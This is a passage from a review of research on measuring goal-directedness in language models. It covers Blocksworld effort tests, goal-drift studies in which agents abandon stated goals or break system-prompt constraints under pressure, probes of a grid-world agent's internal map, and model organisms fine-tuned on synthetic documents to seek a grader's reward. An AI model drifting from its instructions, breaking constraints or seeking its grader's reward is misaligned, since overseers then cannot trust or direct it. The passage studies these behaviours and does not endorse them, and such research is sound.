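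The simulation then adds a random error to the true height of every block and picks the two blocks that look tallest. For example, suppose three blocks are 9.0, 8.4 and 8.1 cm tall, and the errors are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.2 cm. The blocks appear to be 8.9, 7.9 and 8.3 cm tall, so the simulated agent stacks the first and the third, which gives 17.1 cm instead of the possible 17.4. The average over 10,000 such rounds is the ceiling.

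### Eight models and up to five blocks

The experiments took place in Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that the model controls through text. It can reason freely before each action, and the environment replies with an update. There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks behind the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
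| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, say how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out tower heights, picking the best arrangement |
| Plan and Execute | The same, but also build the towers | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | The same as Plan and Execute, with unknown heights | All five |

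In Plan and Execute, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant excerpt from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues queried eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, and discarded runs that exceeded a step limit, usually about 100. They also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies.

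Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, by margins too small to be sure. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts these two models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It argues that the test is mostly saturated, so the test could not show whether a later model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. Newer models have long superseded all eight, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. A useful rerun would probably need harder tasks.

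The Plan and Execute results show what GD adds to a plain performance score. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD because they built arrangements about as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. The GPT-4 models built almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others in the larger task, so their GD was lower.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built a suboptimal pair of towers without taking them.

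Taking fewer measurements is not always a sign of slacking, though. In another run, the same model had to find the tallest two of four blocks. It measured each block once, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 measurements per block and still built the tallest possible tower. A model that has to state the height of one particular block can't use this shortcut. Everitt and colleagues respond that taking fewer measurements might have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not. GD avoids the problem because it depends on the towers built, not on the number of measurements.

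Some of the failures look more like confusion than lack of effort. In a Combined run with three blocks, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated the heights at about 6, 8 and 6 cm. It chose to stack the 8 cm block with a 6 cm block, which makes the lower tower 6 cm, although stacking the two 6 cm blocks together would have made it 8 cm. In a Plan and Execute run, a model worked out the right arrangement and then stacked the wrong blocks. If a model avoids such mistakes when it does the subtasks alone, they lower its GD just as lack of effort would. GD therefore measures how much of its ability a model fails to use, and calling the shortfall "unwillingness" is a further interpretation.

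### Checks on the measure

The models ranked in roughly the same order by GD on all four tasks, which suggests that GD measures something fairly stable about a model. Everitt and colleagues also compared it with two tests adapted from the study of human motivation. In one, the model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower falls at a certain height, and the model can then give up or start again. Ranking the models by the average height they reached gave the same order as GD, except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight tested.

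The other test counts how many measurements a model takes when estimating a single height. Each extra measurement helps less than the one before, so continuing to measure is a sign of persistence. The median count matched the GD ordering except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This agreement is notable because a model that measures more carefully in the subtask raises its own ceiling, which lowers its GD for the same towers. However, the mean count showed much less of a pattern. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so a high count could come from a loop rather than persistence.

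Context length, rather than a lack of effort, could also explain the drop in performance. Language models often do worse as their context, the text they take as input, gets longer, and larger tasks produce longer contexts. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so that the context was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they were given the full task directly. The main exception was again Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in long contexts on the Combined task with four or more blocks.

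This control rules out length as the main cause, at least for the Gemini models, but an experimenter who asks for the height of block a, then block b, then block c has done part of the planning. Everitt and colleagues reply that, in the logs, the models nearly always worked out how to approach the full tasks. In the tasks with two towers, though, every model needed a hint that its first idea for an arrangement might not be the best one.

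The most direct check was to change the model's motivation in a known direction. Everitt and colleagues did this in the Information Gathering task by adding a line to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The encouragement improved performance and the discouragement reduced it, especially with five blocks. They also found that the encouraged model still fell far short of its simulated ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with their report that Gemini 2.0 Flash was close to fully goal-directed on this task.

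Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, ran a broader version of this test with ten motivational prefixes, five models and tasks ranging from programming to creative writing. Prefixes that described a task as futile or meaningless reliably reduced effort, performance and answer length, as judged by another language model or by counting tokens. Prefixes meant to motivate, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects.

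One explanation is that the models were already trying about as hard as they could, so their effort could only go down. But a discouraging prefix may also work as an instruction, since a model told that there is no point in trying hard could reasonably conclude that the user would be happy with a quick answer. In that case the prefix has changed the goal, and a model that does less is pursuing the new goal faithfully. The "why bother" result is therefore weaker evidence for GD than it looks. This objection applies less to the "really go for it" result, because a taller tower was the goal with or without the prefix.

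### When the subtasks also get half an effort

GD depends on the assumption that a small subtask takes less motivation than the larger task it belongs to. If a model also holds back on the subtasks, its ceiling will be too low and its GD too high, and a model that held back to the same degree everywhere would score 1. Suppose the model in the earlier example could reach 17.4 cm, but the simulation gave 17.0 cm because the model also stopped measuring early in the subtask. Its reported GD is 0.75, but the correct value would be 1.5/2.4, or 0.63.

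Everitt and colleagues argue that their results vindicate the assumption because, if it were false, either all the models would have appeared fully goal-directed or context length would have explained the drop. This argument shows that the models put less effort into the larger tasks than into the subtasks, but not how much they held back on the subtasks. A simple test would be to add "really go for it" to the subtask prompts and see whether the estimates improve, but Everitt and colleagues report results with this kind of prompt only for the full task.

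Nahum and colleagues provide mixed, indirect evidence. Their motivating prefixes did not reliably improve performance on single tasks, which suggests that models already put in most of the effort they can on them. But when asked to rate their motivation from 0 to 100, the models gave lower ratings to repetitive tasks, and measuring one block again and again is such a task. The ratings correlated only moderately with performance (0.33 to 0.41).

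The simulated ceiling for the two-tower tasks has its own bias. There are 15 ways to divide five blocks into two towers. If a model listed only 10 of them in the subtask, the simulation draws 10 at random and so misses the best one a third of the time. A model that knows the heights would presumably think of the more balanced arrangements first. In that case the ceiling is too low, which again makes GD too high.

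Another problem is that the models may have goals besides the stated one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish tasks promptly, which could conflict with stacking blocks precisely. They compare this to people and animals, who always weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy.

A slight preference for brevity would be enough to have this effect. If blocks of 9.0 and 8.5 cm are competing for one place in the tower, the model will choose the shorter block 34% of the time with one reading of each, and 21% of the time with four readings of each. The six extra measurements raise the expected height by 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.07 cm, which is roughly 0.01 cm per measurement. The instructions set no limit on measurements, so a model that cared only about height should continue, but even a slight preference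 for finishing would outweigh so small a gain.

Later work also finds that language-model agents gather too little information. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes this to developers typically optimising agents to complete tasks in as few interactions as possible. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, one better than the other. A standard algorithm for such choices mostly picked the better peer and occasionally tried the other. The language models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that models similarly tend to commit to an early idea and struggle to revise it. None of these papers compares the agents with a ceiling derived from subtasks, so they don't show whether the agents could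 have explored better but chose not to.

### Keeping a goal over a long run

The Blocksworld tasks are short, but over a longer run an agent may gradually stop pursuing its stated goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Technical Report*, studied this by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, goals that required different stocks. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pressed it towards the other goal without instructing it to switch.

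The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent that goes from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. Comparing the two runs controls for ability, much as the subtasks in GD do, because an agent that is bad at choosing stocks will be bad in both runs.

When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The generally more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. But drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other consideration. This suggests that much of the original drift came from how the agents interpreted the goal.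 A fund manager who receives many worried letters about pollution might well conclude that "maximise profits" was not meant to exclude everything else.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to its main goal of minimising emissions, and then return to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted from the main goal in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they had bought for the temporary goal than at buying the right new ones.

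To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. In most cases the agents then drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of such messages. They conclude that agents tend to imitate the behaviour in their context, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They also advise against using their test to compare future models, since the best model tested showed so little drift.

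In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B), with GPT-4o mini for comparison. All five stayed at or near zero drift under 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had them continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

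Results also depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent orders an emergency room queue with the goal of putting insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. In this setting, nearly all the models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered. The researchers think this is mainly because the task involves simple sorting and fewer tools.

If trained-in goals compete with stated ones, agents should drift more easily in some directions than in others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, using coding agents that had to complete 12 requests while obeying a constraint in the system prompt. In one experiment, the constraint was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code favoured security. GPT-5 mini violated the constraint in none of its ten runs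 at first, but in all of them by the ninth request. There was far less drift when the constraint favoured security and the comments opposed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to its constraints in this experiment but drifted towards privacy and security in others. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

An agent might break a constraint by mistake. Saebo and colleagues therefore had another language model look for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. It confirmed GPT-5 mini's violations on security checks. But in a related experiment without pressure, it did not confirm violations that the automatic check had found, which suggests that the agents had failed to follow the instruction. This is another way to separate inability from unwillingness. It doesn't require a task that splits into subtasks, but it relies on the agent stating its intentions.

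Without pressure, recent agents stay on task for a long time. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built browser games from written specifications, averaging about 1,000 model calls per run. A language model then judged whether operations sampled from each quarter of a run still served the task. The share that did was 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. Most of Kimi K3's lapses broke working rules, such as starting to code when told only to plan. Excluding those, its share was 99.3%.

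An agent can stay on task without using its full ability. Human players compared the games without knowing which agent had made them, and much preferred those made by the two OpenAI models. Bai and colleagues estimate that each OpenAI model would win about 69% of comparisons with an average opponent, compared with 26% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 spent most of its debugging on checks that never displayed the game, while the other two relied mainly on full builds and tests. Kimi K3's behavior resembles that of a model that builds a tower after measuring each block once. But Kimi K3 may have lacked the skill to test a running game well, and we can't tell whether it did without an estimate of the best result its abilities allow.

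A model with a high average score can also fail badly in occasional runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, discusses Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs fell into a loop of failure and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to how full the context was.

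The studies of drift measure different things: money invested, constraints broken or operations that serve the task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no general criterion for goal drift, and that drift can be hard to distinguish from acceptable adaptation. An agent that scores zero for drift on one test may therefore not score zero on another.

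### What the prompt leaves open

An experimenter who states a model's goal in the prompt can score the model against that goal, but small differences in wording can change the result. Menon and colleagues compared two prompts, only one of which said explicitly that the agent had to use its whole budget for the goal, including the stocks it already held. After taking over a drifting run, GPT-5 mini fell short under the vaguer prompt but consistently met the goal under the explicit one, so its apparent drift may have been a reasonable reading of an incomplete instruction.

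The prompt also doesn't determine whose instructions a model will follow. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to state the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so someone who read only the current prompt would have been wrong about what they were pursuing.

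Sometimes an agent's goal legitimately changes during a run. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that followed its original plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter of a run. Nearly all of the departures still served the task, typically because of additions approved after the plan was written. Bai and colleagues therefore judge a long run against its current goal. The experimenter has to record such changes, or a test will mistake following an approved change for drifting from the goal.

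Behavioural scores also cannot show whether the model represents the goal internally. Arghal and colleagues investigate this by probing a model's activations in a grid world. The scores cover only the goal in the prompt, but developers can also instil a goal by fine-tuning.

For GD, the most serious omission is that Everitt and colleagues' prompt asks for the tallest tower without saying how much an extra measurement should count against the result, so the model may rely on a trade-off it learned in training. An experimenter could instead state a penalty for each measurement. In the example with blocks of 9.0 and 8.5 cm, six extra measurements gain about 0.07 cm. Taking all six would be worthwhile if 0.005 cm were deducted from the final score for each, but not if 0.02 cm were. A model that stopped early under both penalties would either be giving brevity more weight than it was instructed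 to or be bad at judging the value of information, which the experimenter could test as a separate subtask.

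## Checking behaviour against what the model represents

An agent can pursue a goal and still act wrongly if it misreads its surroundings. The mouse with a poor sense of smell, which gets the cheese 80% of the time, has a MEG of only 0.19 nats. If it always goes to the side where it believes the cheese is, scoring its moves against its beliefs would give the maximum of 0.69 nats. GD allows for such errors only if reading the surroundings is one of the subtasks.

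Arghal and colleagues tried this correction on a language model. They decoded a map of its surroundings from its activations and checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given that map.

### Behaviour in the grids

The researchers told GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, on grids 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide. Wall density ran from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with no circular routes) in steps of 0.2. For each of the 30 combinations, they generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each, stopping a run after 1.5 times the minimum number of steps. The model received the whole grid as text before every move, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything. In an earlier trial, the researchers hid parts of the grid, and both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends.

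A move counts as right if it begins one of the shortest routes to the goal. The share of right moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in full mazes. An agent that pursues the goal but navigates imperfectly would show this pattern, and so would one that puts less effort into harder tasks. Some mistakes may also come from thinking too briefly, because the researchers had to set the model to low reasoning effort. Otherwise it did not finish reasoning on large or dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

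Reflecting a grid, rotating it, transposing it or swapping the start with the goal did not significantly change any measure of performance. The model was evidently responding to the layout rather than following a habit such as going right.

The model was less robust to distractions. When a locked door blocked the route and the model needed a key, it reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed but the key remained, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, whereas a random step in an open room approaches any given square about half the time. On grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key lying on one of them in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned from games and similar texts that keys lead to progress. But in their prompt for these grids, they also explain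 at length how keys work and stress that the agent must pick one up before it can open a door, so the model may be over-applying that instruction when it fetches a useless key.

### Reading a map from activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations, without changing the model. Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at three formatting tokens that separate the prompt from the model's reasoning. Their probe takes these activations and a square's coordinates, and predicts whether the square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produces a map. During training, the correct answers come from the true grid.

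A probe made of a small neural network labelled between 69% and 76% of squares correctly, depending on the size of the grid. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, never got above 39.1%. The researchers infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the linear probe would have failed in any case. For each label it computes

score = w·h + ax + by + c

where h is the activations, x and y are the coordinates, and w, a, b and c are fixed by training. The activations add the same amount to a label's score on every square. Scores of this form can only cut a grid along straight lines, so all the squares with a given label form one solid block. Such a probe cannot draw a wall around an open room, however the model encodes it. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

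The better probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret. The example grids in the prompts have walls around the edge, which fill 24 of the 49 squares on a 7×7 grid, and a probe could learn to label those from the coordinates alone. A flexible probe may also memorise patterns that have little to do with the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real task. On a grammatical labelling task, linear probes scored better on this measure than neural-network probes of similar accuracy. Arghal and colleagues report neither a control task nor a probe given only the coordinates.

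The evidence is stronger for the positions of the agent and the goal, which vary from grid to grid, so the probe can't learn them from coordinates. But the decoded positions are imprecise. On the largest grids, the probe labels the true goal square as "goal" 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares with that label are correct, so it labels about a dozen squares per grid as the goal. If the probe has to choose one square for the goal and one for the agent, it is right about 80% of the time on 7×7 grids and only 20% to 40% of the time on 15×15 grids. Its choices are less than two squares off on average.

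### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

For each step of a run, the researchers placed the agent and the goal on their most probable squares, computed the shortest routes on the decoded map, and scored the model's move again against those routes.

| Grid width | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
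| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures come from inaccurate or fuzzy representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

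That conclusion assumes that the model believed the decoded map, and the other columns give reason to doubt this. If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid. On average they fit it worse, 82.5% against 86.9%. At the published rates, 27 of every 1,000 moves on the smallest grids were wrong. The decoded map accounts for about 13 of these, but it also makes about 85 right moves look wrong. On the largest grids, it accounts for about 128 wrong moves per 1,000 and makes about 130 right ones look wrong. Most of the mismatch on small grids must therefore come from errors in the probe or from the model not acting on what the probe reads.

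Errors in the probe can also make a mistake look like a false belief by coincidence. Suppose a mouse always knows where the cheese is but goes the wrong way 20% of the time, and a probe misreads the mouse's belief 30% of the time. Three in ten of the wrong moves will coincide with a misreading, so the mouse will seem to be acting faithfully on a false belief. Such coincidences are more likely on a grid, because two of the four moves are often right. If the goal is above and to the right in an open room, moving up and moving right are equally good, so even a goal placed at random would make any given move right nearly half the time.

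A fair test would therefore compare 57.9% with the rate for a map unrelated to the model's beliefs, such as the true grid with random errors as large as the probe's. The comparison should also match grids for difficulty, since hard grids may produce both bad moves and bad decoding. Arghal and colleagues give no such baseline. In an appendix, they report the reverse rate, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the true grid. It is 86.6% on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest, so even on the largest grids, the true grid accounts for apparent mistakes on the decoded map about as well as the decoded map accounts for real ones.

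Coincidence is a less likely explanation in sparse grids, where the decoded map accounted for 88.4% of wrong moves at density 0.2 and 82.4% at density 0.4, compared with 37.4% in full mazes. But the probe misses between 17% and 33% of walls. If the model heads straight for the goal when a wall requires a detour, and the decoded map lacks that wall, the move counts as right according to the map. The rate doesn't distinguish between a model that failed to register the wall and one that registered it but planned badly.

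The researchers attribute the poorer fit to their choice of a single square each for the agent and the goal, which discards the model's uncertainty. They therefore also allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most probable squares, and more moves then counted as correct than on the true grid. Allowing more squares would raise the score to some extent with any map. If the goal is two squares to the right in an open room, only a move to the right is correct. Adding the squares just above and below the goal as possible goals makes three of the four moves correct, so an agent moving at random would score 75% instead of 25%. The true grid had only one agent and one goal throughout. Adding possible squares to it in the same way would have made the comparison fair.

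### What changes during reasoning

The decoded maps come from activations before the model starts reasoning, but the model chooses its move after reasoning. When Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the end of the reasoning, overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. According to their conference poster, the probe found 83% of goals before reasoning and 56% after, while its success with walls stayed at 68%. Their separate decoding of the distance to the goal improved slightly, with the average error falling from 3.16 steps to 2.67.

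One proposed explanation is that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings to selecting the next move. The model may instead never have needed the map at those tokens. A language model can draw on every earlier token in its context, including the grid, so information missing from the last few tokens may still be available to it.

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, because a decoder given its own earlier guesses could extend them into a plausible route. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, the best decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations worked better, though only 7.3% of five-move predictions were entirely correct. Larger decoders did not consistently do better, which is some evidence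 that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself.

Random guessing would get all five moves right 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is too easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction. If an agent repeated its previous move 70% of the time, a decoder that guessed the first move at random and then repeated it would get all five right 0.25 × 0.7⁴ of the time, or 6%. The next-move result is much more convincing than the evidence for long plans.

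### Changing what the model represents

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) accordingly includes use by the model among its criteria for calling an internal representation a belief, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. To test for use, researchers can edit the model's internal map to move the goal, then check whether the model heads for the new position even though the prompt still shows the old one.

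Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They chose pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, where no move was right in both grids and the model answered both correctly. They then copied activations from one grid's run into the other's, either at the grid tokens or at the places where they had applied their probes. They patched one layer at a time, testing three layers, and the move never changed in 456 attempts. In a control where the same move was right in both grids, patching left the move unchanged all 144 times, so the procedure did not simply break the model.

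Patching all layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Patching the grid tokens is close to replacing the grid in the prompt, and patching the token before the answer is close to replacing the answer, so neither result shows that the model uses the map that the probe found. The null results don't rule this out, because the information may be spread over several layers, as the researchers suggest.

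A language model's spatial representations can affect its answers. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), replacing a model's middle-layer activations with those for an altered spatial state shifted its outputs towards that state. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on orientation tasks by 29%, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect.

The closest follow-up to the grid-world study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes mistaken beliefs a less likely explanation for at least some errors. Its team, which includes several of the earlier researchers, tested GPT-OSS-20B on one 9×9 grid with a key and a door. They asked the model directly whether the neighbouring squares were walls. In 15 positions it was right about all four directions every time, whereas probes were right between 73%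 and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. So the probes sometimes misread walls that the model could identify. In three cases where the model had walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These mistakes don't look like false beliefs, although three cases are very few and a direct question may bring out information that the model had not used when it moved.

Okcu and colleagues also split each move's shortfall into the loss from uncertainty and the loss from acting against the decoded belief. In their worked example, the agent is unsure of its position. Given its belief, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up 3.95. If it knew its position, it could expect 5.34. If it moves right, it loses 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48 by choosing badly given its belief. They call this loss the belief-action gap. It loses another 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39 through uncertainty.

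Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the agent's position became harder to decode. Reasoning therefore seems to improve the agent's choice of move without making its internal map clearer. The sizes of the gaps are less informative, because the values come from inverse reinforcement learning with a soft-optimal policy, and the fitted policy predicted only 45.2% of the agent's post-reasoning moves in positions not used for fitting.

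Changing the written reasoning affected the model's moves much more than changing its activations. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move, the model switched to it in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% confident, and in every case where it had been less than 70% confident. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a chosen move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Even replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected only 20.8% of moves.

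*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found a similar dependence on written reasoning in two Qwen models that had to move files without touching locked ones. When a model was given reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, it acted on that reasoning instead of its own history. A map decoded before the reasoning begins would miss whatever the model then writes, and an error in that writing could lead to a wrong move even if the map was correct.

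Accurate information also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B and two other models for hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's strategy. As a control, which the grid-world study lacks, they trained an equally simple predictor on the information in the prompt. It performed near chance on the harder questions, so the models, rather than the probes, must have inferred the hidden facts. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games, and steering the models towards a particular belief had only a weak effect on their moves. If a measure of goal-directedness attributed all of these models' mistakes to false beliefs, their scores would be far too high.

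The strongest evidence that a false belief can cause a navigation error comes from a much simpler model, a network trained only on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The network sometimes made impossible turns. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that its internal map was accurate but that it sometimes represented the taxi as being at the wrong intersection. Earlier researchers had concluded that the map was incoherent.

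They then edited that position, moving the taxi on the internal map to another intersection one step from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases after an edit towards a random intersection. Strengthening the representation of the true position removed most of the mistakes, raising the share of rides without an impossible turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Attributing the model's errors to its map in the grid-world study would require the same kind of result.

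The network also has a separate representation of the direction of the destination. Without this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations, so Beckmann and colleagues could disable the pursuit of the goal while leaving the knowledge of the streets largely intact. By adjusting another internal direction, they could make the taxi wander as it had in training or take something close to the shortest route. This adjustment would make a good test for MEG or GD, since either score should rise as the taxi is steered towards the shortest route.

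## Language models trained to favour a known authority or objective

Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's position on a network's internal map and found that the taxi's route followed the edit. A similar experiment can change a language model's beliefs about what other people want and check whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, built a measure on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They then tried the measure on models they had trained to please one known party. Few studies have so directly tested a measure of what a language model pursues.

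### Beliefs about the grader

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader scores its answers. The grader may be another model or, for programming tasks, a set of tests that run the code. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward does not necessarily meet this definition, since, as Turner argued, training on reward need not produce an agent that seeks it. The definition covers both a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake and one that pursues it as a means, for example to avoid modification.

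During training, pleasing the grader and doing what the developers intended usually produce the same behaviour, just as heading for the coin and heading right do when the coin is always on the right. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a case where the model knows that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. The experimenter could describe this conflict in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues noted that the model might not believe it, since it would be odd for OpenAI's leadership to care about quotation marks, or might recognise a test and do whatever it thinks the testers hope to see.

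They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on articles, memos and textbook passages that another model has written as if some claim were true. Each claim took about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents describe what an authority prefers but never show an AI model acting on that preference, because the model under test could then copy the behaviour it had seen.

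The claims concerned three Python style choices: building a list with a loop or a one-line comprehension, using single or double quotes, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The authorities were an OpenAI grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European Union law on code style.

### The log-odds gap

The measure requires two fine-tuned copies of the same model. In the first copy's documents, for example, the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the experimenters count how often each uses double quotes. If the rates are R₁ and R₂, the gap is

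ln( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader, and a negative gap means that it favours users. If the first copy uses double quotes in 90% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap in log-odds is 2.20 − (−0.41) ≈ 2.60. If another model's copies use them 99% and 88% of the time, the difference is only 11 percentage points instead of 50, but the gap is again 2.60, because the change of belief multiplies the odds by 13.5 in both cases. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds so that a strong habit doesn't hide the effect of a belief. They also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which keeps the gap finite when a copy always or never uses a style.

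Suppose each authority adds a weight to the log-odds of the style it prefers, as in the soft-optimal rule for a single choice, and the model's ordinary habits add b to the log-odds of double quotes. With weights g for the grader and u for users, the log-odds of double quotes are b + g − u in the first copy and b − g + u in the second. The gap is therefore 2(g − u), which doesn't depend on the model's habits. It measures only the difference between the two weights, so a model with g = 5 and u = 3.7 has the same gap of 2.60 as a model with g = 1.3 and u = 0, although the first gives far more weight to both authorities.

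### Three organisms and a measure that failed

Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms from GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as the one in the grid-world study. They put the model in a simulated workspace where documents attributed conflicting wishes to the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and instructed it to act for one of them. They kept only the runs in which the model's final action matched that party's wishes. The model then rewrote the reasoning in those runs to present pleasing the party as its own aim instead of an instruction. They fine-tuned one organism per party on the rewritten runs, using about 34 million tokens for each.

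To check the organisms before using them, the researchers asked each one which authority it optimised for and placed it in 54 new workspace scenarios without instructing it to favour any party.

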